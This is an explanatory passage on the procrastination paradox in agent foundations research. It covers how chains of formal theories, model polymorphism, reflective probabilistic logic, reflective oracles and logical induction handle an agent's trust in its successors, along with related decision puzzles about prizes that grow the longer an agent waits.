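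If the goal is that something never happens, Tₙ only needs to trust that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proves that the world is never destroyed, but the world is destroyed at step 5,000. A finite calculation would show this, and Tₙ₊₁ can carry out that calculation, so it would also prove that the world is destroyed. A consistent theory can't prove both, so if Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and proves that the world is never destroyed, this must be true. Tₙ can carry out the same argument, so it trusts Tₙ₊₁ about every statement of this form.

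This is all the agent needs to approve a successor with a "never" goal. The successor takes an action only after it has proved "if I take this action, the goal is met". A finite calculation can check whether it takes the action, so the whole conditional is again a "never" statement. Fallenstein's example of such a goal is "do not destroy the world". The example assumes that a computer could in principle simulate the world, so that a finite calculation can always check whether "the world still exists at step t" is true.

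The reasoning fails for a "sometime" goal. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proves that somebody presses the button at some step, but nobody ever does. No finite calculation can show that nobody ever presses it, because there is always another step to check. Tₙ₊₁ could therefore prove this false statement and still be consistent, so an agent that knows only that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent can't rule out the error.

Łełyk and Walsh cite a standard result showing that the theories in Fallenstein's chain can't provide this trust in some other way. Adding true "never" statements to Peano arithmetic is not enough to prove that all of Peano arithmetic's "sometime" theorems are true. Each Tₙ is Peano arithmetic with one such statement added, so it can't prove that these theorems are all true, let alone that all those of Tₙ₊₁ are. The theorems are all true, since the theories are sound, but the agent has no general proof of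 this. An agent that discounts future value can still use the chain, because a limited stretch of the future determines nearly all of a plan's value.

The theories also get weaker along the chain. T₀ proves everything T₁ proves and more, but a successor would use T₁ because an agent using T₀ can approve a successor that uses T₁ and not one that uses T₀. The loss is smaller than it sounds. Logicians measure a theory's strength with an ordinal, and since ordinals can't decrease forever, all the theories from some point on have the same one. Fallenstein conjectured that every theory in the chain has the same ordinal as Peano arithmetic, but had not had time to check.

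### How much trust can descend forever

In an endless chain of sound theories, each theory can trust the next about "never" statements, but they can't all trust the next completely. Logicians have since located the boundary quite precisely. They call a theory 1-consistent if it is consistent with every true "never" statement. Equivalently, every "sometime" statement it proves is true, provided a finite calculation can check each particular case. A theory is 2-consistent if what it proves is also true for a further kind of statement that no single observation could confirm or refute, such as "from some step on, the machine never fails again".

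Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection Ranks and Ordinal Analysis*, located the boundary between these two. The table shows, for each kind of trust, whether a program could list an endless chain of theories in which each theory proves this trust in the next and also deserves it.

| What each theory trusts the next about | Example | Does such a chain exist? |
|---|---|---|
| "Never" statements (consistency) | The world is never destroyed | Yes |
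| "Sometime" statements with checkable cases (1-consistency) | Some agent presses the button | Yes |
| "From some step on, never" (2-consistency) | The machine eventually stops failing for good | No |
| Every statement of arithmetic (soundness) | All of these | No |

The five-line proof with the button already explains the third row for theories that extend Peano arithmetic. In that proof, an agent presses if no search, however long, finds a proof in its theory of a later press. "Agent m presses" is therefore a "never" statement, and Bₙ is the statement that such an agent exists, which is the kind of statement 2-consistency covers. So the proof still works, and the theories end up wrong, even if each theory trusts the next only about statements of this kind.

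Łełyk and Walsh prove a more general version differently. Removing the first theory from an endless chain leaves another endless chain. Suppose a base theory assumes that such a chain exists. It can then use the first theory's trust in the second to show that the same assumption holds, without contradiction, for the shortened chain. The base theory plus the assumption would therefore prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, this combined theory must be inconsistent, so no such chain exists.

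These results also show that the theorem depends on the condition that a program can list the theories in the chain. Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov had each asked whether chains of 2-consistent theories are possible when no program can list them. Łełyk and Walsh found that definable chains exist for 2-consistency and every stronger degree. How complicated a chain's definition has to be depends on how sequences of theories are encoded in arithmetic. An agent could not use these chains, because it could not work out which theory comes next.

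A still stronger kind of trust concerns statements about all sets of numbers, which need a richer language than that of ordinary arithmetic. Pakhomov and Walsh prove that there is no infinite sequence of sound theories in which each proves that the next is right about such statements, even if no formula defines the sequence.

Another objection to the endless chains is that they are artificial. According to Walsh, all the known examples rest on self-reference and similar tricks, while the theories mathematicians actually use seem to be ordered so that every descending chain ends. He quotes three logicians who call this ordering of natural theories "one of the great mysteries of the foundations of mathematics". For an agent, an artificial theory may be good enough if its theorems are true. But it is odd for an agent's trust in its successor to depend on whether the number 4,812 encodes a contradiction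 in set theory, and designers might reasonably want a better basis for that trust.

### What a sound chain does to the button

Suppose every agent in an endless line uses a sound theory and presses the button unless it has proved that a later agent will press it. If they all waited, the first agent would have proved that a later agent presses the button, which would be false. A sound theory can't prove anything false, so at least one agent must fail to find a proof, and that agent presses the button.

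This argument doesn't depend on how much the theories trust each other, and it doesn't establish when an agent will press the button. In Fallenstein's chain, the first agent will usually press it at once. To wait, it would need to trust its successor about a "sometime" goal, and it has no general reason to, so it presses by default. It waits only if it can prove in some other way that a later agent will press. For example, it might know that the fifth agent's suggester is empty and that the fifth agent will therefore have to press by default.

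Chains of 1-consistent theories are more puzzling, because each agent does trust its successor about "sometime" goals, so the button argument seems to work at every step. Suppose we limit the length of the proofs each agent can search, for instance to 2ⁿ symbols for agent n. A finite calculation then determines whether an agent presses, so Bₙ is an ordinary "sometime" statement. The five-line proof still works, and every Tₙ proves that a later agent presses. This time the statement is true, because the theories are 1-consistent.

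The agents can all be right only if the proofs become too long. Repeatedly along the line, an agent reaches its limit before it finds the proof that would have let it wait, and the first such agent presses the button. Raising the limit to a faster-growing function doesn't prevent this, as long as Peano arithmetic can prove that the function always gives an answer. The same argument applies to the new limit, so the proofs must outgrow it too.

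In Visser's chain the proofs stay fairly short, since each theory only has to check the guard up to its own number. With a generous enough limit, every agent finds its proof and none of them ever presses. This agrees with Łełyk and Walsh's remark that Visser's theories are not 1-consistent, which means they are wrong even about events that a finite calculation could confirm.

A designer who wants to know whether the button is safe therefore needs to know that the theories are sound, or at least that their "sometime" theorems are true. Knowing that the agents can approve each other isn't enough, because they can do that in the unsound chain too.

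### Parametric polymorphism

In all the chains, the agent must switch to a new theory at every step, which is awkward. Parametric polymorphism, later renamed model polymorphism, lets the agent keep the same theory. According to a document from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, the approach passed peer review, and Fallenstein and Soares presented it at a conference on artificial general intelligence in 2014.

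The idea is to add a symbol κ to the language, which stands for some whole number that the theory does not specify. The agent counts only what happens up to κ steps from now. Its theory T cannot prove that κ is below any particular number, so the agent can't treat any date as the end of the world. In its simplest form, the trust axiom reads:

If κ is above 0 and T proves a statement about κ, then the statement is true of κ − 1.

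This is weaker than self-trust, because the agent may only use its successor's conclusions after lowering κ by one in them. The axiom is also true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the axiom makes no claim. If κ is 1, it requires T's theorems to be true when κ is 0, which they are because T's axioms hold in that case. If κ is 2, the axiom's truth follows in the same way from the case of 1, and so on. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the statement T proves is different from the one the agent concludes.

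The shift by one suits a "never" goal. Suppose the successor acts only if it can prove that the world will be safe for κ steps from its own starting time. The agent can conclude that the world will be safe for κ − 1 steps from that time. Since the successor starts one step after the agent, this period ends κ steps from the agent's present. If the agent also checks that the coming step is safe, it has proved safety for all κ steps. It can therefore approve a successor that uses the same theory T, and each successor can approve the next in the same way, forever.

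To put off pressing the button, the agent has to prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing over the next κ steps. T's theorems are true for every value of κ, including 0. When κ is 0, only the present step counts, so pressing achieves the goal and waiting doesn't. T therefore can't prove that waiting is as good, and the agent presses immediately.

In this simple form, the method also rules out sensible investments. If the agent could accept a small loss now for a large gain at the next step, the gain wouldn't count when κ is 0, so T couldn't prove that the trade is worthwhile. A designer could add an axiom that κ is at least 10, but because of the shift, the agent's successor would have only "at least 9", which brings back the finite countdown.

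The approach has remained mostly theoretical. The Future of Life Institute (2019) reported on a project by the computer scientist Ramana Kumar, who had worked on the theorem-proving side of this research. Kumar thought his team had built much of the necessary infrastructure and better understood what a prototype agent based on model polymorphism would require.

### Why the solutions did not satisfy

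Demski (2015), in *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, reported on a MIRI workshop about how an agent can trust successors it can't predict. He wrote that researchers had usually presented the problem as a choice between the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, but that model polymorphism and the consistency waterfall each avoid both. This is only partly true of the consistency waterfall, which removes the Löbian obstacle for "never" goals but gets the button pressed for "sometime" goals mainly because the agent can't trust its successor.

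Demski nonetheless called the existing solutions "by no means satisfactory". He thought their success on the two standard examples made it harder to see what was wrong with them, so he collected further tests from the workshop's discussions.

In the first test, an agent with a strict safety requirement examines its own code. If it cannot prove that it will act safely in future, the requirement may lead it to destroy itself. Agents in the endless chains avoid this by rewriting themselves, but they must do so every time they examine their code. An agent that uses model polymorphism does not need to rewrite itself. Yudkowsky objected that such an agent passes the test only on a technicality, since it trusts its later selves merely because they are later.

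In another test, an agent facing a hard decision sees an exact copy of itself, in the same situation, settle on an action. The agent knows that the copy acts only on proofs, and it would save time by taking the same action. Model polymorphism doesn't allow this, even though the agents in the endless chains could learn from their own successors. The copy's proof is about κ, but the agent may only conclude something about κ − 1, which is one step short of what it needs for a decision it has to make now.

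One commenter thought the agent should refuse to imitate the copy. Suppose a perfectly reliable predictor tells the agent that it is about to take some action. If the agent infers that the action must be safe because it only takes safe actions, it will take whatever action the predictor names. According to the commenter, some particular version of the agent has to check that the action is safe. An agent that relies on the prediction makes the same mistake as the button agents, except that it passes responsibility between copies at one moment instead of between successors over time. Demski accepted the point and added the condition that the copy must have reached its decision on its own.

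In a third test, the agent proves a difficult theorem, writes it in a notebook and comes back to it a week later. It can work out that it must have proved the theorem, but it can't infer from this that the theorem is true. The mathematician Nik Weaver proposed that the agent act on a statement if it can prove the statement, or prove that it has a proof of it, or prove that it has a proof that it has a proof, and so on. The agent treats all of these as equally good grounds for action, but it doesn't add the statement to its theory, because that would create a contradiction.

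Demski judged that this solves the notebook problem but not the Löbian obstacle. The agent can show that its successor will have grounds of this kind, but it can't show how many layers of "has a proof that" those grounds will contain, and it needs a definite number. The proposal doesn't bring back the endless delay if the theory is sound. If a sound theory proves "there is a proof of a later press", then that proof exists and the press happens, so the agents can't all wait.

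Other proposals change the logic itself. A Löb-safe logic drops or weakens one of the rules used to prove Löb's theorem, so the theorem no longer follows. This may not get the button pressed, because the button argument doesn't use Löb's theorem. If the logic avoids the contradiction but keeps full self-trust, the agent can still prove that waiting is harmless, and it will wait forever.

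## Agents that trust by probability instead of proof

An agent that reasons with probabilities can doubt that its successors will press the button, and even a slight doubt is enough to make it press the button itself. Probabilities also seemed to offer a way around the Löbian obstacle, since an agent that can't prove its own conclusions trustworthy might still be able to consider them very probably true.

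To trust a successor it can't predict, an agent needs probabilities for mathematical statements, including statements about those same probabilities. Ordinary probability theory isn't enough for this. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains, the standard theory of rational choice assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent already knows every logical consequence of what it knows. If such an agent knows that its later self will act rationally, it also knows which optimal policy that self will follow.

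### A logic with beliefs about its own probabilities

Paul Christiano proposed such a system in 2013 and worked it out with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász at a MIRI workshop. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's theorem that a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. Christiano's system has no definition of its own truth, but it can describe its own probabilities almost exactly.

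Write P(φ) for the probability that the system assigns to the statement φ. The language has a symbol for P, so its sentences can mention these probabilities. P must be coherent, which means that it respects the laws of logic and probability. It must also obey a reflection principle:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

For example, if the system assigns probability 0.7 to a statement, it is certain that this probability is between 0.69 and 0.71. The same holds for any narrower range around 0.7, but the system need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

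Yudkowsky's announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, uses the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%" to show why exact self-knowledge would fail. A system that knew its exact probability for this sentence would also know whether the sentence was true, so it would have to assign a probability of 1 or 0. But 1 would make the sentence false, and 0 would make it true. Under the reflection principle, the system can assign exactly 0.3. It is certain that the value lies between 0.2999 and 0.30001, and it gives a 30% chance to the value being slightly below 0.3.

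Christiano and his colleagues proved that such a P exists, but their proof doesn't show how to compute it. According to the announcement, the Löbian obstacle would remain until somebody produced a computable version and showed how a self-modifying agent would use it.

The button agent relies on an exact comparison, because it waits only if waiting is worth just as much as pressing. So the lack of exact statements matters for it, although one author, in the discussion of the announcement, called this a modest limitation because programmers don't rely on two decimal numbers being exactly equal either.

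### A doubt that removes itself

Fallenstein found in 2014 that an agent using this logic can still put off pressing the button forever. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) mentions the brief technical report on this result, *Procrastination in probabilistic logic*.

A short argument shows how the delay can arise. Line up agents 0, 1, 2 and so on, all using the same P. Write Bₙ for "some agent after agent n presses the button", and let agent n press exactly if P(Bₙ) is below 1. Then:

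1. Suppose P(Bₙ) is below 1 for some n.
2. Any agent that comes after agent n+1 also comes after agent n. So P(Bₙ₊₁) is no higher than P(Bₙ), and it is below 1 too.
3. By the reflection principle, the system is certain that P(Bₙ₊₁) is below 1.
4. It is therefore certain that agent n+1 presses.
5. That makes it certain of Bₙ, which contradicts line 1.

So P(Bₙ) is 1 for every n, and no agent presses. The system can't maintain even a one-in-a-million doubt about the successors, because it can derive that such a doubt would make the next agent press.

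The post *reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* explains this kind of error using the sentence G, "this sentence has a probability below 1". By similar reasoning, P(G) must be 1, so the system is certain that P(G) is below 1, although it is exactly 1. By the reflection principle, the system is also certain that P(G) is above 0.99, 0.999, and so on. No ordinary number is below 1 but above all of these, so the system's beliefs can only be true of nonstandard numbers. The post proves that every coherent P that includes Peano arithmetic and satisfies the reflection principle has this fault. Yudkowsky's note reached the same conclusion about endless chains of theories that prove each other sound.

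The button agents therefore rely on a successor that doesn't exist. That successor either presses because of an infinitely small doubt or comes after every numbered agent.

The post traces the fault to countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of infinitely many mutually exclusive cases holds is the sum of their separate probabilities. If we require this only for finitely many cases, the probabilities can apply to ordinary numbers. But this doesn't make the agent press the button, because the probabilities of the individual sentences stay the same.

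The logic also provides less self-trust than its designers wanted. An agent that relies on a successor with the same P would like P to assign a high probability to its own good behaviour. According to *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, no coherent P that obeys the reflection principle can assign positive probability to the claim that P is coherent and obeys a version of the principle stated inside the logic. Researchers had hoped that a small positive probability would be enough, since the system could then strengthen its trust step by step. Demski wrote in 2015 that, as far as he knew, nobody had established whether Christiano's logic overcomes the Löbian obstacle.

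One possible repair is to make the self-knowledge less precise. In the discussion of the impossibility result, a participant trying to break Fallenstein's proof suggested a principle that specifies a probability only to within some margin ε. If the system then couldn't show that the probability of an eventual press is above 1 − ε, the agent would keep enough doubt to press. Someone replied that they recalled Christiano having a proof against such principles for small margins, but gave no details. A separate comment then sketched an argument that a suitable self-referential sentence could probably defeat the principle, with the caveat that the argument might rule out only something slightly stronger.

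### The button with reflective oracles

Jessica Taylor found the same failure in a simpler setting that grew out of Christiano's logic. The setting uses an oracle, an imaginary device that programs can consult for answers they couldn't compute themselves. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines an oracle that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. Each question has the form "Does program M return 1 with a probability above p?" The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

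The random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether its own probability of returning 1 is above one half, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. The oracle can answer yes or no with equal probability. The program then returns 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case either answer is allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can meet these conditions for all programs at once.

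An agent can use the oracle to find out which of two actions has the higher expected utility. If the expected utilities are equal, either action is optimal, and the oracle's answer determines which one the agent takes.

Taylor applied this to an endless line of agents that all consult the same oracle. For each agent i, she defined two programs. Aᵢ returns 1 if agent i presses the button. Bᵢ returns 1 if agent i or a later one presses it. Pressing is worth 1 to agent i, and waiting is worth the probability that Bᵢ₊₁ returns 1. This gives three conditions:

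- If P(Bᵢ₊₁ = 1) is below 1, agent i must press.
- If P(Bᵢ₊₁ = 1) is exactly 1, agent i may do either.
- Bᵢ returns 1 if Aᵢ or Bᵢ₊₁ does.

If Bᵢ ran the agents one after another, it would run forever when no agent pressed the button. Taylor's version uses the oracle to produce an answer with the right probabilities, so it always finishes.

Suppose P(Bᵢ = 1) is below 1 for some i. Because Bᵢ returns 1 whenever Bᵢ₊₁ does, P(Bᵢ₊₁ = 1) is also below 1. Agent i therefore presses, so Bᵢ is certain to return 1, which contradicts the supposition. So P(Bᵢ = 1) is 1 for every i.

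This result doesn't restrict what the agents do. Every agent faces a tie, so the oracle's answers may lead all of them to press, only the seventh, or none. If none presses, every Aᵢ returns 0, but every Bᵢ still returns 1 because Bᵢ₊₁ does. All three conditions hold, and the oracle's answers imply that some agent presses the button even though none does.

Taylor's result shows that endless waiting is allowed but not inevitable. If each agent broke the tie by flipping a fair coin, the chance that none of the first twenty pressed the button would be less than one in a million. But choosing an action that is optimal by the oracle's standard doesn't guarantee that the agents will reach their goal.

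In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that when finitely many such agents interact, they play a Nash equilibrium, which means that no agent could do better by changing only its own action. Endless waiting isn't an equilibrium, because any agent could raise the outcome from 0 to 1 by pressing. The theorem doesn't rule it out here, though, because it doesn't cover an infinite line of agents, where no program could run the whole game and report the result.

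Christiano's logic can also support a bad choice in a single decision. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* described an agent that can either take a guaranteed 5 or choose an option that yields 10 unless a particular self-referential sentence is true. The sentence has a probability of 0.1, so the second option should be worth 9. Yet the logic seems to allow a probability assignment P under which the agent is certain to take the 5 and expects the other option to yield less than 5. The agent never tries the other option, so nothing corrects this expectation.

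Reflective oracles are closer to real computation than they sound. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), some are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answers. The paper also notes that it is hard to justify assuming that all players use the same oracle. That assumption is easier to accept for the button agents, since they may be later versions of a single agent.

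### The missing base case

A reader of Taylor's derivation objected that the button argument is an induction with no base case. The reader proposed a well-founded relation between agents and their successors, meaning that no line of successors goes on forever. This could hold because the universe is finite, or because the first agent builds such a limit into its successors.

Taylor's conditions show that this works. If agent 100 is the last, B₁₀₁ always returns 0, so agent 100 must press. Any earlier agents that wait are therefore right that somebody will press.

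The reader also called the final step of the informal argument invalid. That criticism doesn't apply to Taylor's derivation, which correctly proves that every Bᵢ returns 1. The mistake is to conclude from this that somebody presses. That would follow if there were a last agent, but in an endless line each Bᵢ can return 1 because Bᵢ₊₁ does, even if nobody ever presses.

The remedy is a problem if the agents are supposed to keep going indefinitely, because a built-in limit on the number of successors eventually runs out, like the countdown in the hierarchy of theories. A designer could instead limit how often the agents may pass on one particular task. The commenter on Demski's list of problems who objected to imitating a copy wanted something similar for every decision, and thought model polymorphism was on the right track for this reason.

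### Whether an endless hand-over matters

Another reader asked why an infinite hand-over matters when real agents are finite. Many ways of reasoning fail when an agent can wait as long as it likes, so the problem might come from the infinite setting rather than from the agent. The reader also offered a possible answer, which they attributed to Soares. People see at once that the button has to be pressed now, even in the infinite case. A theory that misses this doesn't capture how people reason about such cases, and we would want it to before relying on an AI's reasoning.

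In reply, another participant agreed that the problem comes from agents endlessly leaving the task to their successors, and thought that a utility function in which late actions matter little would probably avoid it. But the participant wasn't sure we would want such a function, and asked whether a wonderful human civilisation that lasted for any finite time could be almost as good as one that lasted indefinitely. If not, the distant future matters too much to ignore.

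The participant also explained why the button matters for trust between successors. Christiano's logic and reflective oracles were both candidates for building an endless line of AIs that trust each other, but both fail this test. The reader accepted the explanation but still found it intuitively hard to take the paradox seriously.

If an agent sees even a tiny chance that somebody will switch the whole system off before the next step, it presses the button. Unlike doubt about its successors' reasoning, this doubt doesn't disappear when the agent thinks about itself, because it concerns an outside event.

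However, a finite life protects an agent only if the agent expects its life to end. A machine that will run for ten years, but whose model of the world has no last step, can put off its goal for all ten and be scrapped without achieving it.

### Logical induction

A later theory, logical induction, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them day by day. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) proves that such a system's estimates of its own current probabilities become more accurate over time. If its probability for a sentence on a given day lies clearly inside some range, then on that day it assigns a probability close to 1 to the claim that it lies in that range. The required margin and the remaining uncertainty both shrink towards zero over time. The paper also considers sentences that are true exactly if the system gives them a low probability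 on a particular day, and compares them to the paradox of the unexpected hanging.

These theorems are about the probabilities the system assigns, so they don't show what an agent using it would do with the button. An agent that compared pressing and waiting exactly would press if it had any doubt that its successors would. If it ignored small differences, it might wait once that doubt became small enough.

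The second kind of agent is similar to those researchers have studied most. According to *Embedded Agency*, the results on trusting unpredictable successors apply only to limited decision procedures, such as satisficers, which accept any option that is good enough. A satisficer that requires a 99 per cent chance of success can put off pressing the button without being certain that a successor will press it.

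## A prize that grows for as long as it is left

The button agents in the earlier sections gain nothing by waiting, so a slight doubt about their successors is enough to make them press. If the prize grows while the agent waits, the agent has a reason to wait, and such doubts may not outweigh it.

Suppose an agent gets t units of utility for pressing a button at step t, so pressing at step 5 gives it 5 units and pressing at step 6 gives it 6. Whichever step it picks, it would have got one more unit by waiting one more step. An agent that always prefers the later step therefore never presses the button and gets 0, which is less than it would have got by pressing at any step.

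An agent can wait forever even when its utility is limited. The capped prize from the opening section is worth 1 − (1/2)^t at step t, so pressing at step t + 1 is always worth (1/2)^(t+1) more than pressing at step t.

By step 10, the agent with the capped button risks nearly the whole prize by waiting, and can gain at most another 1/1,024. With the uncapped button, the possible gain from waiting is unlimited at every step.

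An agent can end up waiting forever because of a calculation that looks careful. Suppose it rates each situation by the best payoff it can still reach from there. Waiting keeps all the later payoffs within reach, so the rating after waiting is always 1 for the capped button and infinite for the uncapped one. Pressing always gives less, so the agent waits. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, describes such agents as moving through states that they value more highly than anything they can achieve in finite time. He thinks some common machine-learning methods are vulnerable to this problem, because they estimate the value of a situation from the estimated value of the next one. He argues this from the form of the equations, not from the behaviour of a trained system.

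An agent that asked what it would actually do later would be harder to fool. If it foresaw that it would never press, it would value waiting at 0 and press now. But accurate foresight doesn't give it a workable policy either:

1. Suppose that at every step the agent correctly predicts its later choices and does what is best given those choices.
2. At step t + 1 it could press, so from there it gets at least the prize for step t + 1.
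3. That is more than the prize for step t, so at step t it waits.
4. This holds for every t, so the agent never presses and gets 0.
5. At step 1 it would then foresee this, and pressing at once would be better than waiting, which contradicts line 1.

Therefore, no agent can meet the description in line 1. Whatever policy an agent follows, at some step it either wrongly predicts its own behavior or fails to take the best action.

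### Paying to wait and gambling with the prize

The agent may even give up utility to keep waiting. In one of Casper's examples, a reservoir of utility doubles at every step, but maintaining it takes a fixed amount of utility each step. Suppose it starts at 2 units and upkeep takes 1 unit a step. Emptying it at once yields 2. Emptying it after one step yields 4 − 1 = 3, after two steps 8 − 2 = 6, and after ten steps 2,048 − 10 = 2,038. Waiting one more step always adds more than the upkeep takes away. An agent that reasons this way at every step loses 1 unit a step forever and never empties the reservoir, so its losses grow without limit.

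In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) tell a similar story about a man in Purgatory. God offers him two days in Heaven in exchange for one day in Hell, and makes the same offer again each time the man is about to leave Hell. After n days in Hell he has earned 2n days in Heaven. If a day in Heaven is as good as a day in Hell is bad, leaving at that point puts him n days ahead, just as the uncapped button is worth n at step n. He accepts every offer, so he spends eternity in Hell.

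A fee has a different effect on the capped button. Suppose the fee is 0.01 for each step of waiting. Waiting from step 5 to step 6 gains 1/64, or about 0.016, which is more than the fee. Waiting from step 6 to step 7 gains 1/128, or about 0.008, which is less. Step 6 is therefore the best time to press, and an agent that reconsiders when it gets there still has a reason to press. Any fixed fee, however small, has this effect because the gains from waiting eventually fall below it.

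Casper also describes a gamble. At each turn the agent can quit with its winnings or flip a fair coin. Heads multiplies the winnings by some factor above 2, and tails reduces them to zero and ends the game. The table shows what happens if the factor is 3, the agent starts with 1 unit, and it plans to quit after a set number of flips.

| Planned flips | Chance of leaving with anything | Winnings if every flip is heads | Expected value |
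|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 9 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 59,049 | about 58 |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | about 3.5 billion | about 3,325 |

Each further flip raises the expected value by 50% but halves the chance of leaving with anything. An agent that maximises expected value will always flip again, so tails is certain to come up eventually, after two flips on average, and the agent will leave with nothing.

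In Casper's own version, the agent also loses k units if tails comes up on turn k, so an agent that never quits loses 2 units on average. A naive calculation still gives the game infinite value because it counts the winnings the agent had before tails came up, which the agent could have kept only by quitting.

This game ruins the agent quickly, whereas with the buttons it waits forever. The game's problem also depends on unlimited utility, while the capped button's problem doesn't. Suppose nothing can be worth more than 1,000,000 units to the agent. After twelve heads it has 531,441 units. Another heads could no longer double that, so the agent quits. It will still leave with nothing 4,095 times out of 4,096, but it has a best policy.

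### Landesman's charitable trust

The problem also comes up in charity. Landesman (1995), in *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?*, considers a donor who wants to do as much good as possible and has to decide when a trust should spend its money. The capital earns compound interest, and there will still be people in need later. Whatever date the donor picks, a later one might have helped more people.

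Suppose the capital earns 5 per cent a year and it always costs $100 to help one person. A trust with $1,000 could help 10 people today or about 1,315 people in a hundred years. Waiting another year would let it help about 66 more, and the year after that would add still more.

Unlike the buttons, the trust depends on assumptions about the world that may be wrong. The cost of helping somebody may rise faster than the trust's capital. The good it does may also compound faster than the capital, since a child whose life it saves today may go on to help others. In either case, the trust should spend its money now.

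A trust can also lose everything, in which case a donor who keeps waiting is playing a slow version of the triple-or-nothing game. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that war, theft or a change in the law wipes out the capital. The expected capital still grows by about 2.9 per cent a year, so waiting one more year always looks worthwhile. But the chance that the trust survives for a thousand years is about one in 600 million.

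Setting a date doesn't help if whoever is in charge can reconsider when it arrives. *The philanthropist's paradox*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a donor who believes that only people who exist at the time of a decision matter. In 2017 he decides to invest his money and give it away later. By 2067 different people exist, and he decides to wait again for the same reason, so he puts the money in a trust for those who will exist in 2117. His executors reach the same conclusion at every review, and the money goes out only at the end of the universe, when nobody who was alive in 2017 is left to benefit. This donor's preferences shift because the group he wants to help changes over time, but Landesman's donor can want the same thing throughout and still have the problem.

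### Can each choice be rational?

Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a version of the puzzle from the philosopher John Pollock, who asked in 1983 when one should drink a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves forever. Arntzenius and colleagues count this as a relative of their own puzzles, and they use an apple to show where such reasoning goes wrong. Satan cuts the apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that she decides on them all within an hour. Eve wants above all to stay in the Garden of Eden and, after that, to eat as much apple as possible. She can stay if she takes finitely many pieces, but must leave if she takes infinitely many. One piece never makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so if Eve is sure that taking a piece won't affect her later choices, she does better to take it. This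 is true of every piece, so she takes them all and has to leave. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that each of her choices is rational, and that she suffers because she can't bind herself in advance to stop.

This diagnosis fits the button case less well than the apple case. Eve gains by taking a piece whatever she does about the others, but the button agent gains by waiting only if it presses at some later step. If it will never press later, it should press now. An agent that waits forever has therefore either mispredicted its own choices or not thought about them. Arntzenius and colleagues make the same criticism of the man in Purgatory, who never considers which later offers he will accept.

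Philosophers disagree about whether Eve's way of choosing is at fault. Arntzenius and colleagues reject the idea that a sequence of choices can be irrational when every choice in it is rational, because people only ever face one decision at a time. Another defence is that a decision rule isn't at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents that can't bind themselves. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) shows that this principle would have surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and concludes that we should reject it.

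*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* gives another reason to be suspicious of Eve's reasoning. It compares her situation to having intransitive preferences, which go round in a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Philosophers usually treat such preferences as a clear sign of irrationality, because somebody could drain the agent's money by charging a small fee for each swap. The growing prize has a similar structure. Pressing at step 2 is better than pressing at step 1, pressing at step 3 is better still, and so on. But an agent that always follows these preferences never presses, which is worse than pressing at step 1, and the reservoir agent also loses something with each swap.

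Eve can avoid the problem by following evidential decision theory, because refusing one piece can be evidence that she will refuse the others. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this reasoning because they hold that only the effects of a choice should count. If a button agent took waiting now as a sure sign that it would always wait, it would press at step 1. It would avoid the endless wait but collect the smallest prize.

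### Settling for a good-enough time

If there is no best time, an agent could settle for one that is good enough. With the capped button, it might require a payoff within 0.001 of the least upper bound, which is 1. Step 10 is the first that qualifies, since its payoff falls short by 1/1,024.

Arntzenius and colleagues suggest something similar for a person whom God allows to choose any finite lifespan. If the value of a longer life approaches a limit, the person should pick a very large number of years, which will get close to that limit. But if every additional year is worth as much as the one before, there is no limit to approach. We can then only rank longer lives above shorter ones, and any threshold for "good enough" would be arbitrary.

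This answer determines a time only once the agent has a standard, and choosing the standard raises the same problem. Asking for a payoff within 0.0001 of the limit instead of 0.001 means waiting only four more steps. If the agent doesn't mind waiting, it has no reason to prefer the looser standard.

Suppose the agent reaches step 10 and reconsiders. If it still wants as much utility as possible, it has no reason to press, because it would gain 1/2,048 by waiting one more step. A true satisficer wouldn't care about this gain, but it has no particular reason to press now either, because pressing at step 11 or 12 would also be good enough. It needs a rule to take the first option that meets its standard. If that standard stays fixed, it will press at step 10 and have no reason to regret it. A small utility penalty for waiting would also give the agent a reason to press at once.

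### Binding oneself to a date

An agent that can bind itself at the start could commit to pressing at step 1,000, which replaces an endless series of choices with a single choice among all the possible steps. But as Arntzenius and colleagues point out about a similar commitment by Eve, that choice still has no best option, because committing to a later step would always be better. An agent that looks for the best step before it commits will put off committing forever.

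The agent has to pick a date without a sufficient reason for that particular date. Arntzenius and colleagues compare this to Buridan's ass, an old philosophical example in which a donkey stands between two equally attractive bales of hay. We expect a real donkey to walk to one of them rather than starve. The comparison shows that an agent can choose without a deciding reason, but the button agent's position is more awkward because it knows that infinitely many dates are better than the one it picks.

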